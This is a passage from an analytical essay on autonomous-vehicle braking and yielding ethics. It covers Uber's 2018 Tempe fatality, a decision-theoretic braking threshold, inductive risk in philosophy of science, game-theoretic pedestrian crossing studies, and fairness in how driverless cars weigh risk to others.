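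This omission is hard to excuse as an oversight about a rare event. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the road. Uber trained its safety drivers for such encounters with motorised dummies on a closed course, so it expected them to deal with a common danger that its software could not anticipate.

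### Why hard braking had to wait

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around Herzberg on the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she was too far into the lane for the car to steer around her, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (how quickly the braking builds up) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked that the danger was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not warn the safety driver when the second began.

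Uber told investigators it had built in the delay because it was concerned that its unfinished software would detect dangers that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. If the danger persisted after one second, the software worked out whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision, and braked that hard if it would. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

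In Herzberg's case, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, and the safety driver took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

The delay and Uber's limit on jerk (how quickly braking could increase) both held back hard braking, but by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the limit raised the impact speed more. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, but within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because at 5 metres per second cubed the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. With a limit of 20 metres per second cubed, the figure Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Both speeds ignore any lag in the brakes and the extra distance she would have walked while the car slowed.

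A comparison with the Volvo's own emergency braking supports the same conclusion. Uber's software disabled that system whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, only slightly before Uber's software recognised an emergency. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a similar car at a dummy on a closed course, the car either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

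The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking may be reasonable in software that still makes many errors. It objected to the pause in a system that also did not brake when a collision was already unavoidable and that had no dependable backup.

Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), an early press account, relays a claim from two anonymous sources at Uber that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. The final report doesn't confirm this adjustment, but it documents a design with much the same effect, in which the software ignored unidentified objects until they were in the car's path.

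### The person who was supposed to catch the misses

Uber's fallback was the safety driver, who was streaming a television programme on her phone during the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

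People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB cites supporting research on factory monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and adds that the better the machine works, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure. Uber had reason to suspect that its own safety drivers were not always watching the road, because it had caught 18 of them using their phones in the eleven months to February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos. In the autumn of 2017 it had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

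This matters for the delay before braking because Uber could tolerate the software's misses only by assuming that a person would catch nearly all of them.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on jerk fourfold and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking on. Each car carried two employees again, and a camera alerted them and their supervisor if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

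In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own software on a situation it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled an unfamiliar one. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased the number of false alarms. If that is right, the delay had prevented very few of them, at least at 25 mph. At 45 mph the software has to judge objects from further away, and the result might have been different.

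Uber later sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer. BTW Media (2026) reports that the NTSB closed its recommendation to the unit in 2024.

### Working out the braking threshold

The braking threshold is the probability of a collision above which the car brakes. A short calculation gives this threshold from how bad it is to brake unnecessarily and how bad it is to fail to brake when necessary.

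Let p be the probability that the car will hit someone unless it brakes. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, in any common unit. For the moment, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that braking for a real danger costs nothing. If the car brakes, it has wasted the stop with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·F. If it carries on, the expected cost is p·M. Braking is the better choice when

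(1 − p)·F < p·M,

and rearranging gives

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake once the chance of a collision reaches 1/101, or about 1%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, and at 10,000 times it is about 0.01%. A car following the formula would brake in many situations where a collision is very unlikely. With a threshold of 0.1%, about 999 of every 1,000 stops made right at the threshold would be false alarms. The car would still be right to make them, but passengers would probably think it was broken.

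The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold implies how bad one error is relative to the other. Suppose an engineer decides, without thinking about ethics, that the car should brake when a collision is more likely than not. That 50% threshold is correct only if M equals F, which means hitting a pedestrian is no worse than stopping for a plastic bag. A 95% threshold, the confidence level many scientists use by habit, is correct only if the needless stop is 19 times as bad as the collision.

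#### What the formula leaves out

Braking often comes too late to prevent a collision and only makes it less severe. If braking removes a share r of the harm, the benefit of braking for a real danger is r·M, and the threshold becomes F/(F + r·M). With M at 1,000 times F, a car that could remove only a tenth of the harm should still brake at a probability of about 1%. Uber's rule in effect set r to zero whenever the collision was unavoidable. By the time that rule applied in Tempe, it made little difference, because the permitted braking would have slowed the car by less than half a mile per hour in 0.2 seconds. The car would have had to brake a second earlier to soften the impact usefully.

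A safety driver raises the correct threshold for braking. If that person catches a share c of the software's misses, each miss does only (1 − c)·M of harm on average. With M again at 1,000 times F, a safety driver who catches 99% of misses raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 9%, but one who catches 50% raises it only to 0.2%. A developer who assumes 99% when the real figure is 50% will therefore set the threshold about 45 times too high. A developer who carries a threshold over from supervised testing to a driverless car makes the same mistake, because nobody is there to catch the misses.

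The formula also covers only two options at a single instant. A real planner can brake lightly while it takes another reading. The threshold for light braking should be far lower than for an emergency stop because F is much smaller. The software in Tempe held off braking during the second it set aside for checking, when it could have begun slowing down.

The formula also assumes that p is accurate. If the software reports a 0.01% chance of hitting somebody when the true chance is 1%, even a perfectly chosen threshold will fail.

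### What needless braking costs

F depends on how hard the car brakes and who is behind it. For a gentle slowdown that delays one passenger by two seconds, the official American values used earlier give a threshold of about one in 1.3 billion. Ratios as low as 100 or 10,000 make sense only for stops that might themselves hurt someone.

In the simplest case, the only harm from a false alarm is a chance q that the stop kills somebody behind. Then F = q·M, and the threshold is q/(1 + q), which is close to q when q is small. The car should brake hard when a death ahead is more likely than a death behind caused by its braking. The threshold therefore depends on how dangerous needless stops are.

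Sudden braking by self-driving cars has injured people. According to *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Toyota Highlanders fitted with driving software from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, braked suddenly and were hit from behind by motorcyclists, who were hurt. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, and NHTSA later closed the case.

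Hard stops also hurt the people inside. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes injury records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the American workplace-safety regulator. A firm that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. Zoox's test drivers described abrupt braking for debris that wasn't there. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries at the two companies over 2024 and 2025. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for millions of miles of testing. The first point is fair, and it shows another flaw in the simple formula, which assumes that braking for a real danger does no harm.

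Milder false alarms seem to do much less harm. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating drivers' reports of "phantom braking", in which their Teslas slowed at highway speed with nothing in front of them. The cars were using driver-assistance features, and the person at the wheel was still responsible for driving. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph without stopping, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA saw no significant risk of rear-end collisions in the reported events.

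#### Do rear-end collisions show that cars brake too readily?

Critics often cite how frequently other drivers run into the back of automated cars. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. More recently, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, calculated that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports the figures.

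A car can have a high share of rear-end impacts without having a high rate of them, because if it avoids most other kinds of crash, a large proportion of those left will be the kind that somebody else causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, estimates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers over the same distance. For every 100 crashes human drivers have, Waymo's cars would therefore have 32. About 30 of the human drivers' crashes would be rear-end impacts, compared with about 26 (80%) of Waymo's. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different sets of crashes. The campaigners counted the crashes that Waymo reports to the government, and by Waymo's own figures 43% of those changed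 the car's speed by less than 1 mph.

None of these figures shows how many of the rear-end crashes followed a needless stop. A car can also be hit from behind when it rightly brakes for a child or waits at a red light. To estimate F properly, a regulator would need to know how often each fleet brakes hard needlessly and what happens behind the car when it does. The crash totals leave out needless stops that ended harmlessly, so they can't show how risky a single needless stop is.

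On this evidence, F is close to zero for a slight slowdown on an empty road and substantial for an emergency stop with a motorcycle close behind. A single threshold for all braking would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had a version of this problem long before anyone built a driverless car. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, used it to argue that science cannot be free of ethics. His argument runs roughly as follows:

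1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis about the world completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. How serious a mistake would be is partly an ethical matter.
6. So scientists, as part of their work, make ethical judgements.

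Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A sensible person would demand much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake about it could kill people. The braking threshold expresses premise 4 as a number, where M and F represent how serious the two mistakes are.

Most of the philosophical dispute has been over premise 1. Richard Jeffrey (1956) denied it in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that a scientist need not accept or reject a hypothesis and can just report how probable it is. Other people then combine that probability with whatever is at stake for them. Jeffrey pointed out that the same batch of polio vaccine might be meant for a child or for a monkey, and that the physician and the veterinarian need different levels of assurance. A laboratory that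 only declared the batch safe could not serve both of them properly.

Part of a car could take Jeffrey's way out. The software that detects and classifies objects might report only that there is a 3% chance of a pedestrian on a collision course. But the car must then either brake or not. Carrying on at 43 mph while waiting for more evidence is also an action, and Herzberg would have suffered the consequences. Jeffrey, a decision theorist, accepted that actions depend on values, because they depend on how good or bad the outcomes are as well as on probabilities. The argument is therefore stronger for cars than it was for scientists, since it no longer needs the disputed first premise, only the claim that the car must act without being certain.

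Jeffrey's reply does suggest a useful division of labour. If one part of the software produces calibrated probabilities and another holds M and F, engineers can take responsibility for the probabilities, and a regulator or the public can set M and F without understanding lidar. That would be better than hiding both in a one-second delay.

The division may not be clean. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that weighing errors begins well before the final verdict, including when scientists decide what to count as evidence. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists looked at the same liver slides and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who calls the borderline slides tumours risks making a harmless chemical look dangerous, and one who calls them healthy risks the opposite. Any probability computed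 from the counts already reflects those choices.

Uber's software made choices of this sort several times a second. For each moment, the NTSB's timeline gives one label for Herzberg and one predicted movement. If that is all the planner received, most of the information about uncertainty was lost before the planner decided whether to brake. The label switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" for more than a second, which is good evidence that the software couldn't tell what it was tracking. A cautious design might have slowed the car for that reason alone. Uber's design treated each new label as fact, regardless of earlier labels, and treated unknown objects as harmless. Someone had therefore weighed misses against false alarms in the classification stage too, possibly without noticing. Changing M and F in the planner would not have saved Herzberg if the software kept predicting that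 she was standing still.

Engineers can reduce this problem by passing probabilities between the stages and keeping doubtful readings. They can't remove it, because they still have to choose which objects the software can recognise, how much data on people pushing bicycles to train it on, and how faint a reading must be before the software discards it as noise.

### Would better sensors remove the problem?

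An engineer might reply that the dilemma is temporary. With good enough sensors and classification, p would nearly always be close to 0 or 1, and any threshold in between would lead to the same decision.

A better system can reduce misses and false alarms together, whereas moving the threshold for braking reduces one only by increasing the other. Complaints about Tesla's phantom braking fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, a decline NHTSA attributed to software updates. Complaints had risen after Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone in 2021, but they also rose after publicity about a recall, so they are an imperfect measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily. If Uber's own account of its repairs is accurate, its software also improved, with fewer misses and no increase in false alarms.

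But sensors measure where people are now, and braking depends on where they will be in two or three seconds. Uber's sensors located Herzberg from 350 feet away. Perfect sensors would have identified a woman walking into the road with a bicycle, but they could not have shown whether she would stop in the empty lane to let the car pass, as many people do. Nor can they show whether the woman looking at her phone at the kerb will step out, since she may not have decided herself. No sensor on the car can detect a child behind a van that blocks its view.

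Real dangers are also rare, which keeps the probabilities lower than one might expect. Suppose that in one out of every million moments a pedestrian is truly on a collision course, and that the software always detects this but also raises an alarm in one out of every 10,000 harmless moments. A million moments then produce one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1%. Make the software ten times better at avoiding false alarms and the chance rises to about 9%. That is a great improvement, and someone still has to decide whether 9% is enough for an emergency stop on a busy road. (If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even the 1% is ample.)

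A company can also use an improvement for something other than safety. Software that recognises pedestrians from twice as far away lets a car brake sooner at the same speed, or drive faster with the same uncertainty. Uber ran its cars at 45 mph, at night, with software that could not anticipate someone crossing between junctions. After the death, it limited them to 25 mph with software that could. Better sensors would have made both speeds safer, but they would not have determined which speed Uber should have chosen.

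## Pedestrians who cross, wait or test the car

A pedestrian who is unsure whether to cross decides partly by watching the car. She will probably cross if it slows and wait if it keeps its speed. Meanwhile, the car's software is predicting what she will do. Yielding is therefore a kind of negotiation, usually silent and over within seconds, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other will do.

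Most of the negotiating happens through movement. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews research on how people cross roads. Pedestrians are more likely to think a car is yielding, and to start crossing, if it stops well short of the crossing. The longer they have waited, the smaller the gaps they accept. Some step out, judge the gap too small and go back to the kerb. So the way a car yields changes the behaviour its software has to predict.

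### The crossing game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applies the game to a pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing at the same time. He calls this version "crosswalk chicken".

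The payoffs in the table are invented for illustration. Each side gets 1 for going first, 0 for waiting and −1,000 for a collision. For the car's side, the collision loss represents injury claims and lost business.

| | Car yields | Car carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | pedestrian 1, car 0 | pedestrian −1,000, car −1,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | pedestrian 0, car 0 | pedestrian 0, car 1 |

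Let q be the chance that the car will not yield. Waiting always gives the pedestrian 0. Crossing gives her 1 with probability 1 − q and −1,000 with probability q, so she does better by crossing when

(1 − q) − 1,000q > 0, or q < 1/1,001.

With a human driver, q is often higher than that. The driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, and Millard-Ball says that pedestrians on most streets therefore wait even where they have the right of way. Manhattan is one exception. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes pedestrians there who often insist on their priority and drivers who expect it. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in his model with a driverless car, the pedestrian crossed and the car waited.

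The surest way to win a game of chicken is to convince the other player that you will never swerve. A car programmed to stop for anyone in its path is publicly committed to yielding. Once people know that it will almost certainly stop, anyone who wants to cross can make it wait.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reaches the same result for cyclists. With a human driver, the cyclist in the model goes first about 6% of the time and the driver carries on about 3% of the time. With a driverless car, the cyclist always goes and the car always stops. The model assumes that driverless cars act as safely as possible, so this isn't independent evidence.

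The figure of 1,000 is far too low for a death. By the official American values used earlier, ten seconds of waiting are worth about 3.7 cents and a life is worth $9.4 million. A pedestrian who accepted those values would cross only if q was below about one in 254 million. Pedestrians at a kerb cannot tell that chance from one in 1,000, so they go by whether cars of that kind seem to stop.

#### Would it matter if pedestrians won?

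Millard-Ball expects driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres, because people would cross wherever they liked and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane. Some people would then walk or cycle instead of taking a car, and children might be able to play in residential streets again.

A city that wanted to keep traffic moving could put up fences and enforce laws against jaywalking. It could also excuse driverless cars from liability when a pedestrian was at fault, a possibility Millard-Ball raises in the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*. All of these measures put the burden back on pedestrians. The article compares the choice with one that North American cities made a century ago. Motor vehicles killed 7,000 children in the United States in 1925, but Cincinnati had voted down a proposal in 1923 to mechanically limit cars to 40 km/h (25 mph). Cities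 built playgrounds to get children off the streets.

Total delay isn't enough to decide who should wait. If one passenger and one pedestrian value ten seconds equally, it doesn't matter which of them loses the time. It does matter if a full bus is stuck behind the car, or if the pedestrian is standing in the rain.

### Do people push in front of driverless cars?

The crossing game leaves out several reasons for a sensible pedestrian to hesitate. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball assumes she knows the car is driverless. While human-driven and driverless cars share the road and look alike, she may not know, and may wait to be safe. The car may also be too close to stop. With the reaction time and braking that Graubohm and colleagues assumed, a car at 30 mph takes about 27 metres to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out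 15 metres ahead unless she gets clear in time. The software may also fail, as it did in Tempe, where it did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

Surveys suggest that people expect driverless cars to stop. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises one by Zhao and colleagues (2022), in which 493 people in Australia were more willing to cross in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one in risky situations, and thought doing so was less dangerous. Feng and colleagues (2024) surveyed 589 people in China and found that those with more trust in driverless cars were more willing to cross in front of them.

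A car that signals what it will do may make people even bolder. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), people said how they would cross in front of a driverless car with and without an external display that communicates with pedestrians. With the display, the share who would "cross immediately" rose from 0.65% to 8.50%, and the share who would wait for the car to stop fell from 41% to 30%. The percentages fit a sample of 153, which would mean that the number who would cross immediately rose from one to 13. The others who became readier to cross may have used the display as intended, to confirm that the car was yielding.

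All three surveys record what people say they would do. Accounts from real streets are more mixed. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that driverless taxis kept letting others go first, and one recalled seeing a taxi stand still for more than half an hour. Another said that human drivers dared to cut in front because the taxi would not compete for a lane. This is the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted, but from drivers rather than pedestrians.

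But driverless cars don't always yield either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen times when Waymo cars drove past as he tried to use a marked crossing near his home. One man's experience at one crossing can't give a rate for the fleet, but it does show that a pedestrian would be unwise to treat q as zero.

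### Playing chicken with a real vehicle

At worst, a driverless car that always yields never gets anywhere because people keep stepping in front of it. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution called Sequential Chicken on a small self-driving vehicle.

The one-off game in the table ignores the fact that both sides can keep adjusting as they approach. Sequential Chicken divides each path into boxes and time into turns. On every turn the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose SLOW (one box) or FAST (two boxes), without knowing the other's choice. The model measures everything in seconds, so a collision costs as much as some number of seconds of delay. If the vehicle is y boxes from the meeting point and the pedestrian is x boxes away, the four possible next positions are

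(y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1) and (y − 2, x − 2).

The value of the current position is what each side can expect if both play their best strategies over those four. The software works backwards from the end, when one side has passed or the two have collided.

In the solution, each side chooses SLOW at random, with a probability that rises as they get closer. As soon as only one side slows, the other goes first. There is always some chance, perhaps very small, that neither will slow down, which gives each side a reason to yield.

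Soni and Fox had 27 people walk across the vehicle's path 20 times each. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of walking pace, and the participants had to take small steps, one floor tile at a time. A person on board could cut the power at any moment, in which case the crossing counted as failed. According to the printed instructions, the vehicle, like a human driver, might let participants pass or try to pass in front of them.

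The pedestrian went first in 57% of the situations where the two were on course to meet, and the vehicle in 43%. People yielded more as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. The best fit implied that they considered a collision as bad as losing three seconds. The vehicle's software equated a collision with losing 100 seconds, and Soni and Fox would expect the figure to be in the millions in real traffic. In the simple crossing game, someone who would gain one second by crossing safely and lose three if hit would step out unless the chance of being hit was above one in four.

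Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close approach more than an impact, because the model counts both as a "crash". Participants also knew that a human operator would stop the vehicle. The operator had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings, and each time the participant admitted testing the operator on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These three incidents are minor, but they are direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they are sure a machine will stop.

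The experiment is much weaker evidence about city traffic, because a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second is unlikely to hurt anybody and no participant was in a hurry to get to work.

### May a maker keep people guessing?

A manufacturer could give pedestrians real reason to doubt that its cars will stop by programming them, very rarely, to keep going when someone steps out and they could have stopped. Suppose people step out in front of a fleet a million times a year, and the cars deliberately fail to yield once in every 1,000, roughly the rate in the table at which crossing is no longer worth the risk. If the policy deterred nobody, the cars would hit about 1,000 people a year. Deterrence would lower that number, but it works only on people who know about the danger and can act on that knowledge. The cars would still hit small children, people who were drunk or confused, and people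 who hadn't seen them coming.

A defender of the policy could argue that human drivers already deter pedestrians this way. Millard-Ball, quoted in Maclean's, writes that they "retain the credible threat that they will collide with jaywalking pedestrians". The defender could add that all driving accepts small risks to pedestrians to save time, as the car does when it passes a parked van faster than walking pace.

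Neither argument is convincing. The threat from human drivers comes largely from inattention and slow reactions, which nobody designed as a deterrent. A car that passes a van at a moderate speed will still brake as hard as it can if a child appears. Under the policy of deliberate doubt, a car that has detected a person and could stop hits her so that others will be more careful. Death or injury is also an absurd penalty for delaying a passenger by a few seconds.

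A milder deterrent is easier to justify. People who get used to stepping out in front of driverless cars may do the same in front of human drivers, who stop less reliably. A carmaker therefore has reason to discourage the habit even if its own cars would always stop.

One way to do that is for the car to bluff, behaving as if it might not stop but always stopping in the end. But every car in the fleet runs the same software, so the bluff would no longer work once a few people had called it and posted the videos. A person who believed the bluff might also jump back and fall, or step into the next lane.

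Creeping forward need not involve any bluff, because it can simply show that the car plans to go next. It becomes a real threat if the car can't stop in time for a pedestrian who ignores the signal. On Graubohm and colleagues' assumptions, a car moving at 1 metre per second needs about 1.1 metres to stop, whereas one at 20 mph needs about 15. Edging forward from several metres away therefore puts almost nobody in danger, but a car travelling at 20 mph can't stop for someone 10 metres ahead, so she would have to move to avoid being hit.

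The closeness that may have made Soni and Fox's participants yield is unpleasant even when it is harmless, and someone who walks slowly or sees poorly may find it frightening. Where neither side has priority, that discomfort is probably acceptable if it lets the car take its turn. On a marked crossing, the pedestrian has the legal right of way, and the maker should not program the car to press her to give it up.

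Soni and Fox mention an extension of their model to players of unequal strength, in which the car is less likely to yield to a weaker pedestrian and so goes first more often. This may describe how self-interested players would behave, but it doesn't justify giving the stronger side priority.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) describes cars in San Francisco that began to roll when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road but was still on the crossing. Many human drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules. William Riggs, the researcher who commented on the Santa Monica collision, had been documenting the changes and saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

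Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes the same behaviour from a pedestrian's view. Marc Schreiber was on a crossing when a Waymo car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. He was surprised and guessed that the company had changed the programming. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding on San Francisco's busy streets, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

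A rolling start can be harmless by the stopping test. A pedestrian who has just passed the car might turn back for a dropped phone or have a child trailing behind, but a car that has only begun to move can stop within a metre or two. A car that accelerates hard may need more distance. A regulator would need to know the speeds and distances at which Waymo's cars set off, but neither article gives them.

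David Margines, another product director at Waymo, told the San Francisco Chronicle that assertive driving is more predictable because the car does what people expect of other drivers. SFist reported his claim that the change made the cars safer, but said it had not seen the data. His argument is plausible for drivers following behind, who may not expect a long pause at a crossing that looks clear. It is weaker for pedestrians, since a car that always waited until the crossing was empty would be at least as predictable to them. Waymo also reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have. That figure covers all of its driving, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new behaviour, and it doesn't count people who felt hurried across the road.

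Waymo has a commercial reason to value its passengers' time, because they pay for the ride, while the people on the crossing aren't its customers. Ludwick is right that a stationary car can hold up a whole street, but a company is badly placed to judge how much pressure on pedestrians is acceptable to keep traffic moving.

### Who gets to go first

A car that yields to anyone who steps out favours bold pedestrians. A confident teenager would walk straight out, while an old man with a stick would wait for a gap. In Feng and colleagues' survey, middle-aged people and those who saw more risk were more reluctant to cross. If carmakers respond to bold pedestrians by making their cars more assertive, hesitant pedestrians will probably be the first to give up trying to cross.

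Human drivers also discriminate. In the Portland study described earlier, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) found that they discriminate against black pedestrians. Himmelreich writes in The Conversation that drivers' decisions to yield also depend on pedestrians' age and income.

A car trained on recordings of human driving could reproduce the drivers' racial bias. If its network uses camera images, it could learn to respond to skin colour directly. Engineers could prevent this by giving the planner only each person's position, speed and direction. But if the recorded drivers yielded less in mostly black neighbourhoods, a network that receives the car's location could still learn to yield less there.

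Prediction could also lead to racial bias, in a way that is harder to notice. People whom drivers often pass without stopping may learn to stand further back and wait for a clear sign that a car is stopping. Software trained on those scenes would learn, correctly, that a person standing like that seldom steps out. The car would then keep going, the person would keep waiting, and the new recordings would confirm the prediction. This could happen even if the software contained no information about race. The risk is to be expected from how such systems learn, but the Portland study did not measure it in driverless cars.

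Unequal detection could do harm even if the planner were fair. Suppose the software recognises most adults just early enough for the car to stop from 30 mph, but takes a fifth of a second longer to recognise children or people with darker skin. The car would travel another 2.7 metres before braking and, with the braking value used above, hit them at about 13 mph. An average detection score could hide this difference, so testers should report detection distances separately by age and skin colour, in daylight and at night.

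A fixed rule would remove much of the unfairness in yielding. If the car must stop for anybody waiting at a marked crossing, it no longer matters how boldly they stand or what earlier drivers did. But the car would make more needless stops for people who are only waiting for a friend. A maker that prefers learned behaviour could replay the same scene with only the pedestrian's appearance changed and check that the car responds identically. It would also have to compare real waiting times across neighbourhoods, because the replay would not detect a bias that arises through location or posture.

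### Whose risk counts

Fair treatment of pedestrians also depends on how the planner weighs the risk to them against the risk to the people in the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that most planners that try to minimise risk count it only from the car's point of view. The paper defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, which depends on how uncertain each side is about the other's movements and how badly each would be hurt.

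A driverless car and other road users can face very different risks from the same manoeuvre. When the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may detect exactly where both vehicles are, while the other driver has no idea it is there. In a collision with a cyclist, the cyclist would suffer nearly all the harm.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that could use any of three risk costs. With N other road users nearby and an overall weight w, and leaving out the adjustment for how far ahead each risk lies, they are:

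- egoistic: J₁ = (w/N) × the sum of the risks that the others pose to the car
- altruistic: J₂ = (w/N) × the sum of the risks that the car poses to the others
- collective: J₃ = (J₁ + J₂)/2

The planner adds the chosen cost to penalties for straying from its intended path and speed, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

The researchers tested both settings in 683 simulated scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged, and 65 taken from recordings of an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The changes varied with how uncertain the other road users were about what the car would do, a level the researchers set by hand.

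In one T-junction scene, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. The overall delay was small, with the collective car covering at most about 1.2% less distance than the egoistic one at the T-junctions. Considering others did not always make the car hold back. In a merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its behavior well, and dropped behind when they could not.

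The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk but didn't consistently make the others much safer than the collective setting did. This is evidence against designing cars to protect others without regard for their own passengers' safety.

Equal weighting is an attractive value judgement, but still a value judgement. Someone could argue that passengers should bear more of the risk because they chose the ride and benefit from it, or that a maker owes more to the people who trusted it with their safety. Dividing by N is a less obvious value judgement. If 19 distant cars join a scene that contained only one pedestrian, her risk counts one-twentieth as much against the car's progress, unless the engineers raise w to compensate.

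The choice of perspective should matter even more at a crossing. A car that hits a pedestrian at 20 mph may barely hurt its passengers, so a purely egoistic planner would give little weight to braking for the pedestrian. But Tolksdorf and colleagues describe no scenes with pedestrians, so their percentages can't be applied to crossings.

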